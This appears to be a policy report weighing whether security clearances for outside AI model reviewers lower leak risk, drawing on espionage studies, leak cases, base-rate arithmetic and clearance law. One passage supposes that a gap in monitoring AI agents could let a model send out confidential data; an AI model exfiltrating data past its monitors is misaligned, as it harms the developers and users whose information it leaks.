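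Few of these people seem to have planned their crimes when they applied. Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's security institute, reports on interviews with about 30 convicted spies, none of whom had taken a position of trust intending to spy. The interviews were part of Project Slammer, a government study with serious flaws. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, interviewers asked different prisoners different questions, and the government eventually suspended the project. Prisoners may also have preferred to describe themselves as weak instead of calculating. Still, Herbig and Wiskoff reached a similar conclusion from their own cases.

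The exceptions include some of Cuba's most successful agents. A fellow student recruited Ana Montes for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. She passed secrets for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Cuban officers told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for a job in Washington with access to classified information. He found one at the State Department, which later gave him a Top Secret clearance.

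Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six people who received or kept clearances while they were already spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that clearance and counterintelligence investigators ask different questions, and that a routine investigation will probably miss a competent spy.

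The motives also changed over time. Herbig gives each offender's only or main motive, grouped by when the person began.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing someone else | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Coercion, thrills and a wish for recognition account for the rest. The categories are approximate because researchers had to infer motives from published accounts, including the spies' own excuses.

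An investigation can find debts or relatives abroad, but many motives develop after it ends. About a quarter of the first 150 offenders had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they tried to spy. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, became so unhappy that he asked his supervisors to take away his clearance. They sent him to counselling instead, and he spied for East Germany for years.

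### What the 80% figure leaves out

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 offenders had shown at least one of the problems listed in the government's 13 guidelines for adjudicators, such as heavy drinking, debt or foreign ties. They had no comparison group, so they could not say how many cleared people had the same problems and never spied. For that reason, they don't claim that the guidelines would identify four out of five spies.

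An invented example shows why this matters. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and that 30% of all cleared people have at least one of the listed problems. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person with such a problem is a spy is:

0.8 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.3 = about 0.000027, or 1 in 37,500

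If 80% of all cleared people had one of the problems, their chance would be 1 in 100,000, the same as everyone else's, and the guidelines would have no predictive value. PERSEREC's data can't show which of these examples is closer to the truth.

The sample also leaves out spies whom nobody caught and cases that remain secret. It excludes rejected applicants, so it can't show whether they would have been worse risks than the people who were accepted. Reporters also look much harder for drinking and debts in an arrested spy's life than in an ordinary engineer's.

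Somewhat better evidence supports treating foreign ties as a warning sign. Among the 150 offenders, foreign intelligence services had recruited about two-fifths of those with foreign relatives or other connections abroad, but only 6% of those without. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the offenders and 3.8% of the US population in 2000. These figures suggest that foreign services look for people with such ties, as the guideline on foreign influence assumes. However, the 17% should be compared with the share of naturalised citizens among clearance holders, and most of the offenders were born in the United States.

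### The arithmetic of rare events

Even fairly good vetting performs badly when leakers are rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 candidates for reviewing work, two would later leak. If vetting catches half of future leakers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it will reject one leaker and about 50 harmless people, and admit the other leaker.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of the science behind lie detector tests, includes a similar calculation. Of 10,000 hypothetical employees, 20 are serious security violators, the same proportion as in the first example. The test is set to catch 80% of the violators.

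| | Illustrative vetting | Polygraph calculation |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Future leakers or violators | 2 | 20 |
| Caught | 1 | 16 |
| Missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless people flagged | About 50 | About 1,600 |
| Harmless people flagged for each one caught | 50 | 100 |

The polygraph example assumes a more accurate test than the council thought likely in practice. In another of the council's examples, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, between 95% and 99.5% of the people who failed were innocent, depending on how strictly examiners read the results. If examiners read the results more leniently, they accuse fewer innocent people but miss more spies.

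The National Research Council called the evidence on polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak". Using them to screen employees is difficult partly because there is no particular crime to ask about. Examiners have to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to someone unauthorised, and an honest person may be unsure how to answer. Background investigations use different methods, but the council's calculations apply to any screening method of similar accuracy.

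The first example assumes a 5% false rejection rate, but the real system turns away far fewer people. A system with the Defense Department's 0.22% rate of refusals and revocations would refuse about two of the 1,000 candidates. For it to stop even one of the two leakers, half of those refusals would have to be correct, which seems very optimistic. The official rate doesn't count people who withdraw or never apply because they expect a refusal, so vetting may exclude more people than the rate indicates.

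The screen in the example is still useful. If an agency picked 50 reviewers at random from the original 1,000, the chance of including at least one future leaker would be about 10%. Picking them from the people who passed would cut it to about 5%. Whether that justifies rejecting 50 harmless experts depends on how much damage a leak could do and how easily the agency could replace them. The screen might well be justified for reviewers with access to model weights, but much less so for those reading a report that would only embarrass a company if leaked.

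The result also depends heavily on how common leaking is. At Taylor and Snow's upper limit for the rate of treason, the same screen would have to process 200,000 people to stop one spy, and would turn away about 10,000 harmless people. The National Research Council thought that telling secrets to unauthorised people, including "pillow talk", was probably far more frequent than espionage. Nobody has published a leak rate for outside AI reviewers, and there are probably too few of them to estimate one reliably yet.

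### What investigators knew about four leakers

Four well-known leakers held clearances that gave them access to Top Secret material. Their cases help to show where vetting can go wrong, but not how often it does, since cleared people who never leaked didn't make the news.

#### Edward Snowden

The investigation of Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists NSA documents in 2013, is the clearest example of a poor one. The company USIS reinvestigated him in 2011 and reported nothing negative. An official review later found that USIS had interviewed too few people, according to Government Executive's *Snowden's Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013).

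The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that background investigators never verified Snowden's earlier job at the CIA or spoke to his supervisors there. They found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. They also failed to check his account of a past security violation. In 2012 he took a counterintelligence polygraph, which was inconclusive, and then passed a second one.

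The agencies also shared information badly. In 2010, after Snowden had left the CIA, the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in a shared database. The NSA had checked the database without learning of the entry, and a fault in the alert system kept the NSA from being notified. The government has since fixed the fault.

A better investigation would have found that Snowden was a difficult employee whose CIA managers had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. It might not have identified him as a future leaker, because many people quarrel with their managers and never leak documents. The committee's account is also hostile to Snowden. It did not interview him, and it rejects his claim to be a whistleblower.

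#### Jack Teixeira

Officials knew more about Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer specialist who posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), investigators had found some negative information about him, but adjudicators considered his life as a whole and approved his clearance in June 2021. He had probably begun posting classified information by February 2022.

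The Inspector General does not describe the negative information. *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (MPR News, 2023) reports that Teixeira's high school had suspended him in 2018 over alleged remarks about guns, Molotov cocktails and racial threats. The police refused him a gun permit that year but granted one in 2020. His lawyer said he had returned to school after a psychiatric evaluation. Reasonable adjudicators might disagree about how much this record should count against a teenager, and nothing in the episode suggested an interest in leaking.

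His unit never received the negative information, because investigators don't routinely share their findings. The Inspector General thought the unit might have acted faster if it had known.

#### Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Many of the known warning signs appeared after the Army granted the clearance. A sergeant wrote memos about Manning's distress and outbursts but did not pass them to the officers who could have withdrawn access.

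In 2017, Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist working for an NSA contractor, sent a news site a classified report on Russian election hacking. She had held a clearance for years and had posted strong political opinions online. Those posts were lawful, and an investigator who treated them as a sign of a leaker would have had to reject a very large number of other people.

### Do penalties deter leakers?

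Vetting could also deter leaks by making people afraid of punishment. Applicants learn that the government takes secrets seriously, and they sign an agreement that spells out the penalties. Nobody has measured how many leaks this prevents. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so deterrence depends mostly on how often leakers get caught.

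Background investigations seem to rarely predict or prevent leaks to the press. Agencies reported 120 suspected leaks to the Justice Department in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to figures the department released. Prosecutors charged only a handful of people in those two years. Agencies may miss some leaks and decide not to report others, so the reports don't cover every leak. Many reported cases have an innocent explanation or too many possible suspects. But a reviewer who read only these figures would not expect to go to prison for one careful conversation with a journalist.

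Spies who are caught usually go to prison, though often for shorter terms than in the past. Herbig found that 42% of offenders who began in 1990 or later received a first sentence of less than five years, compared with 12% of those who began before 1980. This is partly because prosecutors have used a wider range of laws. Most of the recent offenders also received no money for spying.

Teixeira reportedly worried that someone would catch him copying out documents at work, but instead of stopping, he took them home and photographed them. Threats may work even less well on people who leak from conscience and are prepared to be punished.

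The vetting system may have helped push one man into spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was deeply in debt as his five-year reinvestigation approached in 1984. He feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and then his job. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him. Most people in his position would surely not have turned to spying, but the risk of losing a clearance gives holders a reason to hide their problems as well as to behave well.

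The checks themselves may deter some leaks. The National Research Council suggested that polygraph screening might discourage spies even if it identified few of them, especially if employees were unsure how strictly examiners judged the results. This is plausible, but the council did not measure the effect. Screening may also deter a tenured professor less than a career intelligence officer, who has more to lose, because the professor could go back to teaching after losing a clearance.

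### Alerts, computer logs and colleagues

Herbig and Wiskoff recommended spending less on checking first-time applicants and more on checking people who already had access, because people change. They found that the most damaging spies had usually held positions of trust for years. The government has largely followed this advice by replacing routine reinvestigations with continuous vetting.

Continuous vetting now produces a great many alerts. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that about 948,000 contractors' employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. The Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, which implies about 10,000 high-risk alerts. A high-risk alert might concern a serious arrest unrelated to secrets, so these ratings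 don't show how many of the people had leaked anything. They also don't show how many leakers caused no alert.

Continuous vetting should be good at finding a spy with sudden debts, but no public evidence suggests that it would have exposed any of the four leakers in time. Their most revealing behaviour took place at work, on government computers or in front of colleagues.

Insider-threat programmes are meant to cover that gap by combining computer logs with personnel records and reports from colleagues. In October 2011, after Manning's leaks, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set them up. Nine months later, Snowden began downloading files in bulk. A fellow administrator noticed that his network drive was unusually full, but accepted his explanation. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee cited an inspector general's finding that the NSA had still not effectively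 implemented its post-Snowden security improvements.

The Air Force had a central insider-threat office by the time of Teixeira's leaks, but nobody gave it the information it needed. Three times, members of his unit saw him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read, and once he was taking notes. During a briefing, he revealed knowledge he shouldn't have had. His superiors twice ordered him to stop. Three people who knew enough to report him deliberately held back, and the Air Force Inspector General concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. Nobody controlled what staff printed on the night shift, either.

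Computer logs worked much better in Winner's case. The NSA found that six people had printed the leaked report, and that only she had emailed the news site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her less than a month after she printed it. By then journalists had the document, so the logs identified the leaker but did not prevent the leak. A developer could keep similar records of which reviewer opened or printed each file, whether or not the reviewers had clearances.

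Colleagues have caught some spies. Co-workers of Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, reported him after noticing his constant photocopying and free spending. But people often prefer not to get involved. Carney recalled that colleagues twice walked in while he was photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him and left. In an opinion poll that Herbig and Wiskoff cite, people were evenly split between reporting a co-worker's security violation at once and speaking to the co-worker first.

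The share of offenders who spied for five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began in 1990 or later. This may reflect better detection, but the data can't include recent spies who are still at work. The woman who recruited Montes began working for Cuba in 1983, and her case became public only in 2013.

### Spies, sellers and people who talk to the press

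The United States designed its vetting mainly to keep foreign agents out of government. President Eisenhower's 1953 order, the basis of the modern system, followed years of alarm about Soviet spies. The system suits some threats to AI companies better than others.

| Type of leak | Common motives | What vetting might find beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Spying for a foreign state | Money, loyalty to another country, pressure on relatives | Foreign ties, debts, unexplained wealth |
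| Selling secrets to a rival company | Money, a better job | Debts, earlier misuse of an employer's secrets |
| Leaking to the press or posting online | Conscience, a grievance, a wish to impress | Earlier leaks, but otherwise very little |

A foreign intelligence service would be most interested in model weights and in weaknesses it could use in an attack, so the case for a clearance is strongest for reviewers who handle those. Even for them, the evidence mostly supports checking for foreign recruitment, and supports the other guidelines much less.

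A rival company would rather have training methods, which a reviewer might give away without stealing a file, by taking a job there and remembering what worked. A clearance investigation would not normally treat ambition or a job offer from another American company as a threat to national security. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. It applies whether or not the thief has a clearance.

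Leaks to the press are the hardest to predict. A reviewer might give a reporter an internal risk report because the company had ignored it and people were in danger. The same willingness to challenge a powerful company makes someone a good reviewer. Screening out everyone who might act on conscience would make the remaining group more discreet but probably less useful.

The distinction is not always clear. Teixeira shared secrets with an online chat group without any apparent wish to help a foreign government, but foreign governments could read them once they spread.

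### The leaks that never happened

Defenders of vetting reply that its successes are invisible, so counting only the spies who got through understates how well it works. An applicant who is refused never gets the secrets, and a person with something to hide may never apply.

Background investigations have had a few visible successes. Glenn Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence officers had paid about $70,000, applied to the CIA so that he could pass secrets to them. He never got the job, and he pleaded guilty in 2010. It isn't publicly clear how much this was due to ordinary vetting and how much to other intelligence about him.

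The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. National trends don't show this either. The Defense Department cut the number of clearance holders from 4.3 million in 1985 to 2.1 million in 2000, and the number of known active spies also fell, but the Soviet Union, the main recipient of their information, collapsed during the same period.

In 1985 a government commission under General Richard Stilwell asked for research to show whether the grounds for refusing clearances really predicted leaks. PERSEREC's studies were part of the response, but they still lack the comparison group that such a test needs. The government already holds records that could provide one:

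- It could take a random sample of cleared people and record how many had each listed problem when they applied. Comparing them with known offenders from the same years would show which problems are really more common among leakers.
- Some people work under interim clearances and are refused after the full investigation. Researchers could compare their security violations during the interim period with those of people who later passed.
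- Some adjudicators are probably stricter than others. If cases reach them more or less at random, researchers could check whether people approved by the lenient ones commit more violations later.
- Agencies could publish how many continuous vetting alerts led to a confirmed leak, and how many confirmed leakers had caused an alert beforehand.

Espionage is so rare that these studies would need to count lesser violations, such as taking documents home or searching files without a need to know. Those are imperfect substitutes because the people who commit them may be careless rather than spies. The records are sensitive, but cleared researchers could study them and publish only the totals.

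AI companies could start collecting similar data now by using the same definitions to record violations by outside reviewers and noting which checks each reviewer had passed. That would eventually let them compare reviewers with and without clearances. The comparison would be fair only if both groups had seen similar material, because reviewers who never see valuable material can't leak it.

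## Does clearing reviewers lower leak risk or move it elsewhere?

Even if a clearance halved a reviewer's chance of leaking, which is more than the evidence on vetting supports, a developer's overall leak risk could fall by much less. The overall risk matters because a secret does the same damage whoever leaks it. Reviewers are a small share of the people who can see a developer's secrets, and a clearance scheme can give other people access as well.

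### Counting everyone with access

To find the total leak risk, multiply three numbers for each group with access, then add up the results:

people in the group × yearly chance that each person leaks × harm per leak

In the example below, every leak does equal harm, so the expected number of leaks a year measures the risk. The numbers are invented because no real leak rates are public.

| Group | People | Yearly chance of a leak per person | Expected leaks a year |
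|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Reviewers without clearances | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Reviewers with clearances | 20 | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| Officials who gain access | 50 | 0.05% | 0.025 |

Before the scheme, employees and reviewers together are expected to cause 2.02 leaks a year. Clearing the reviewers lowers the total to 2.01. If the scheme also gives 50 officials access to the evidence, they add 0.025 and the total rises to 2.035, even though each official is as trustworthy as a cleared reviewer.

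Even if no officials gained access, the scheme would prevent only one leak a century, or about 0.5% of the total. The developer could get the same benefit by lowering its employees' leak rate from 0.1% to 0.0995%.

### When clearances lower the total

The effect of clearing reviewers on leak risk depends mainly on how many employees can already see the item and how many officials the scheme adds. With the rates above, 20 new officials would exactly cancel the benefit of clearing 20 reviewers.

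Most employees never see the most dangerous evidence. Perhaps only ten can open the full collection of prompts that defeat a model's biological safeguards. If so, reviewers who need the whole collection would outnumber the employees who have it, and the reviewers' trustworthiness would matter much more.

| Employees with access | Officials added | Expected leaks before | Expected leaks after | Change |
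|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.01 | Down 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 2.02 | 2.035 | Up 0.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Down 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.0225 | Down 25% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.045 | Up 50% |

Clearances therefore make most sense for a few items that hardly anyone can see and that would be very harmful if leaked, and only if the government keeps its own list of readers short. A developer that treats a clearance purely as a sign that a reviewer is trustworthy can keep the evidence on its own servers and show it to no officials, unless the evidence is classified.

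The table also assumes that reviewers would see the evidence with or without clearances. If a developer refuses to show it to anyone without a clearance, clearing 20 reviewers raises their expected leaks from zero to 0.01. That slightly higher risk may be worth accepting for the better review the developer gets.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The largest group in the example is the developer's own staff, and a clearance scheme for reviewers doesn't cover them. Most employees of AI companies probably don't hold clearances, though no public figures show how many do, and the many foreign nationals among them aren't eligible.

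In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom it accused of bugging the company's executives. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked there since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded it had been there about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

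The room had no camera at the time. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI had found the device five days before this footage was recorded on October 5, though some later reports describe the footage as showing him planting it. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing a second recorder in another room.

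The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, but have not charged him with espionage. He has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential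 documents. OpenAI's October statement came before these allegations, so it may not cover everything he took.

The link to Saudi Arabia is disputed. Prosecutors cite the engineer's WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family about AI projects in the kingdom. They also say the Saudi government booked him and his family one-way tickets to Riyadh for October 12. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail in October because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bond, whatever the amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque.

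On November 24 Tse changed course and agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he would put up half the bond and three old friends would guarantee the rest.

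The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has complied with his release conditions and won't flee. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Whatever the jury decides, vetting outside reviewers could not have kept that recorder out of the room. Requiring clearances for OpenAI's staff would have excluded Alfozan, but only by excluding every other foreign employee. OpenAI says it traced the device to him with the help of its own AI models. Tracing a device or monitoring a room works equally well against employees, reviewers and cleaners.

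### Other staff cases and the developers' response

Prosecutors have also brought cases against Google staff. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* accused the engineer Linwei Ding of stealing seven categories of AI trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The department also alleges that Samaneh Ghandali moved hundreds of files to an outside communications platform while she worked at Google, and that trade secrets from there later reached work devices at two other companies.

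No comparable prosecution of an outside AI reviewer seems to be public, but this is weak evidence of how trustworthy reviewers are. At the rate in the example, 20 reviewers would produce one leak every 50 years on average, and outsiders have had close access to frontier models for only a few years.

Developers have responded by hiring people who used to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs workforce data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries in this field range from $200,000 to $500,000.

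At those salaries, Anthropic's 2026 hires alone would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year. Fifty Top Secret investigations cost the government $294,500. The comparison is loose, since the new staff also deal with hackers and false job applicants, but it suggests that Anthropic thinks the main danger lies somewhere other than with outside reviewers.

Some of AI companies' security work is aimed directly at employees. Constantin, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch its own people in "internal risk" roles. In a filing before its stock market listing, the company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs, and warned that foreign states or competitors could pressure staff after they joined. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and separated its public and private meeting rooms. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents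 need prior approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab's building.

The hiring figures don't measure how many leaks any of this prevents. In the example, the new staff would only have to reduce employees' leaks by 0.5% to match the benefit of clearing the reviewers, which seems easy. Limiting access would help more. If the developer cut the number of employees who could see an item from 2,000 to 1,000, it would prevent a hundred times as many leaks as clearing the reviewers would.

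### Copies on government networks

A clearance scheme can create two new targets for hackers: the government's files on the reviewers, and its copies of the evidence they review.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background investigations in the US, discovered that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were spouses or partners. The hackers used a contractor's stolen login and took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and many completed clearance questionnaires. American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible.

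A foreign intelligence service could use the debts and relatives listed in those questionnaires to choose whom to bribe or threaten. A reviewer who applies for a clearance creates such a file about herself, and if it is later stolen, she could become more likely to leak. It isn't publicly clear whether anyone has used the files from the 2015 theft in this way. That theft prompted the government to start building a new computer system for vetting, which is still unfinished.

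*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress on Executive Order 14409, warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It notes that developers who join the voluntary framework may face closer scrutiny of their models' design, training data and test results. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how the government will pay for it. Underfunding could weaken the security of a database that would be valuable to hackers.

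The warning is a single sentence and gives no probability. In the example, even a 1% chance each year that hackers copy the evidence from a government network would add 0.01 expected leaks and cancel the benefit of clearing the reviewers, before counting any leaks by officials.

The files stolen in 2015 were on unclassified systems, so the theft doesn't show that the government would lose classified AI evidence as easily. Classified networks are generally much harder to enter from outside, but Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all took secrets from classified networks they had permission to use. And however secure the government's copy is, it gives thieves a second place to try, because the developer still has the original.

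Officials can reduce this risk by leaving unclassified evidence with the developer. If an agency's experts read a safeguard report on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, the agency has no copy that could be stolen. For classified tests, the agency could keep the questions and results on its own network and ask the developer only for access to the model.

### What less expert reviewers would miss

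Reviews are meant to find dangers, so a clearance scheme that reduced leaks could still make people less safe if it made reviews worse. Requiring clearances shrinks an already small pool of experts. The replacement for an excluded expert may still be good, but in a narrow subject such as virology, the next-best candidate may be much less capable.

Suppose a developer has ten models reviewed in a year, and one has a serious hidden flaw. The best available reviewers would find the flaw 60% of the time, compared with 50% for reviewers chosen only from people with clearances.

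| | Best available reviewers | Cleared reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of finding each flaw | 60% | 50% |
| Flaws missed a year | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected leaks by reviewers a year | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The clearance requirement prevents 0.01 leaks and causes reviewers to miss 0.1 more flaws. It is worthwhile only if a leak does more than ten times as much harm as a missed flaw. A leak of model weights could easily be that harmful, but a leak of board minutes is unlikely to be. If cleared reviewers were only one percentage point worse at finding flaws, the requirement would break even when a leak and a missed flaw did equal harm.

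Both detection rates are guesses, and the harm of a missed flaw depends on who finds it next. Little is lost if the developer's staff notice it a week later, but if an attacker finds it first, it could lead to the disaster that the review was supposed to prevent. Some missed flaws also cause leaks. If a reviewer overlooks a gap in the monitoring of AI agents, a model may be able to send out confidential data, which security clearances can't prevent because they apply only to people.

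Clearances improve some reviews, such as those of biology tests that draw on intelligence about terrorists. There, the cleared team might find the flaw 70% of the time and the uncleared team 60%. Clearances would then come out ahead in the calculation even if they did not reduce leaks.

Developers could lose less expertise and spend less time waiting for clearances by using mixed teams. One or two cleared members would handle the classified questions, and the best available experts would do the rest.

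### Reviewers who see several developers' secrets

The example may understate the danger from reviewers, because it treats every leak as equally harmful. An ordinary engineer at Google knows some of Google's secrets, but a senior reviewer at METR might know of weaknesses, some still unfixed, in the models and monitoring of several competing companies. One leak from her could help an attacker against all of them. It could also lead the companies to shut out every other reviewer, which would be a large loss.

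If each reviewer sees evidence from five developers and a leak from one reviewer does five times the usual harm, the 20 reviewers contribute 0.1 units of harm a year instead of 0.02. Clearing them then removes 0.05 units, twice as much as the 50 officials add. If everything else stays as in the first example, clearances reduce total harm only when a reviewer's leak is more than two and a half times as harmful as an official's.

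This justifies stricter checks on people who move between developers than on those who visit only one. But the officials would probably see several developers' secrets too. The NSA wants access to all the models, so a leak from its staff could do at least as much harm as a leak from METR's. If harm rises fivefold for officials as well, they add 0.125 to the expected harm while the clearances remove 0.05, so the scheme again increases the total.

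The reviewers would also still account for a small share of the expected harm. Five developers with 2,000 employees each would have ten expected leaks a year, or ten units of harm, compared with 0.1 from the reviewers. For the most dangerous items, which perhaps ten people at each company can see, the reviewers would be the larger risk, contributing 0.1 units compared with 0.05 from employees. Halving the reviewers' leak rate would then cut the combined harm by a third if no officials gained access.

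A review organisation can also reduce the harm per leak. If METR assigned each reviewer to one developer and kept the teams' notes separate, a leak would expose one company's secrets instead of those of five. In the example, this cuts the reviewers' share of the harm by 80%, compared with 50% for clearances, and reviewers don't have to wait for a clearance or be US citizens.

A reviewer who has seen OpenAI fix a gap in its monitoring is well placed to notice the same gap at Anthropic, but strict separation between review teams would prevent that. Teams could share general lessons about monitoring while withholding the prompts, thresholds and unfixed weaknesses that an attacker could use. A few senior people would probably still need to see everything, and they are the strongest candidates for a clearance.

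## Revoking a clearance as pressure on a reviewer

A government can revoke a clearance it has granted, which gives a cleared reviewer a reason not to displease whoever is in power. American courts rarely question these decisions. Since 2025, President Trump has used revocation against former officials, a lawyer and several law firms whose work he disliked. There seems to be no public case of an AI evaluator losing a clearance over a finding, but few evaluators have held one.

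### The Egan decision

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington State that repaired the Navy's nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. His job required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

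In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not judge whether the Navy had been right to refuse Egan a clearance. The opinion states that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Deciding whether to trust someone with secrets means predicting their behaviour, and the majority thought outsiders without security expertise could not sensibly check such a prediction.

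The board could still check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether officials had followed the proper procedure. The opinion also left Congress free to allow more review. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was about what Congress intended in a statute, but that officials have since cited it to claim broad and even unchecked presidential power.

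### Notice and appeal

Agencies' own procedures protect people better than the courts do. ClearanceJobs' *Due Process for Denying or Revoking Security Clearance* (2020) explains that the procedures vary but should conform to one of two executive orders. Executive Order 12968, in the Federal Register, applies when an agency decides that someone doesn't meet the standard for access. The agency must normally:

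- explain the decision in writing, in as much detail as national security permits
- hand over the documents behind it within 30 days of a request, as far as information and privacy laws allow
- let the person reply in writing, bring a lawyer at their own expense and appear in person at some stage
- offer an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field

Under the other order, contractors' employees can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge.

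These protections have large gaps. The agency's head appoints the appeal panel and can make the final decision personally. The head can also cancel a step by certifying that it would reveal classified information and so harm national security, and nobody can appeal the certificate. The steps don't apply when an agency suspends someone's access during an inquiry or decides that the person no longer has a need to know.

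In 2008 the Energy Department used such a certificate to revoke Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni's clearance without a hearing. El-Ganayni, a physicist at a naval reactor laboratory near Pittsburgh, had publicly criticised the FBI and US foreign policy. He sued, claiming retaliation, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2010 because it could not decide the claim without examining the department's reasons.

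### What courts will still hear

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) distinguishes between the reasons for revoking a clearance and the method. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), it refused to hear constitutional claims, including a free speech claim, that challenged the Justice Department's reasons for revoking an employee's clearance. In earlier cases, it had agreed to consider whether the government's questions violated employees' right not to incriminate themselves, and whether someone had started a clearance investigation by knowingly reporting false information.

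This makes quiet retaliation hard to challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes a former Homeland Security employee who said officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. Another appeals court rejected his case in April, citing *Egan*. A reviewer whose clearance never came through would face the same problem.

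### The lifelong duty to submit writing

The nondisclosure agreement binds people for life, even if they lose their clearance. People with access to intelligence compartments also agree to prepublication review, which requires them to submit any writing that may draw on that intelligence for approval before they show it to anyone without clearance. This duty also lasts for life. Agencies such as the CIA impose broader review requirements on their own staff.

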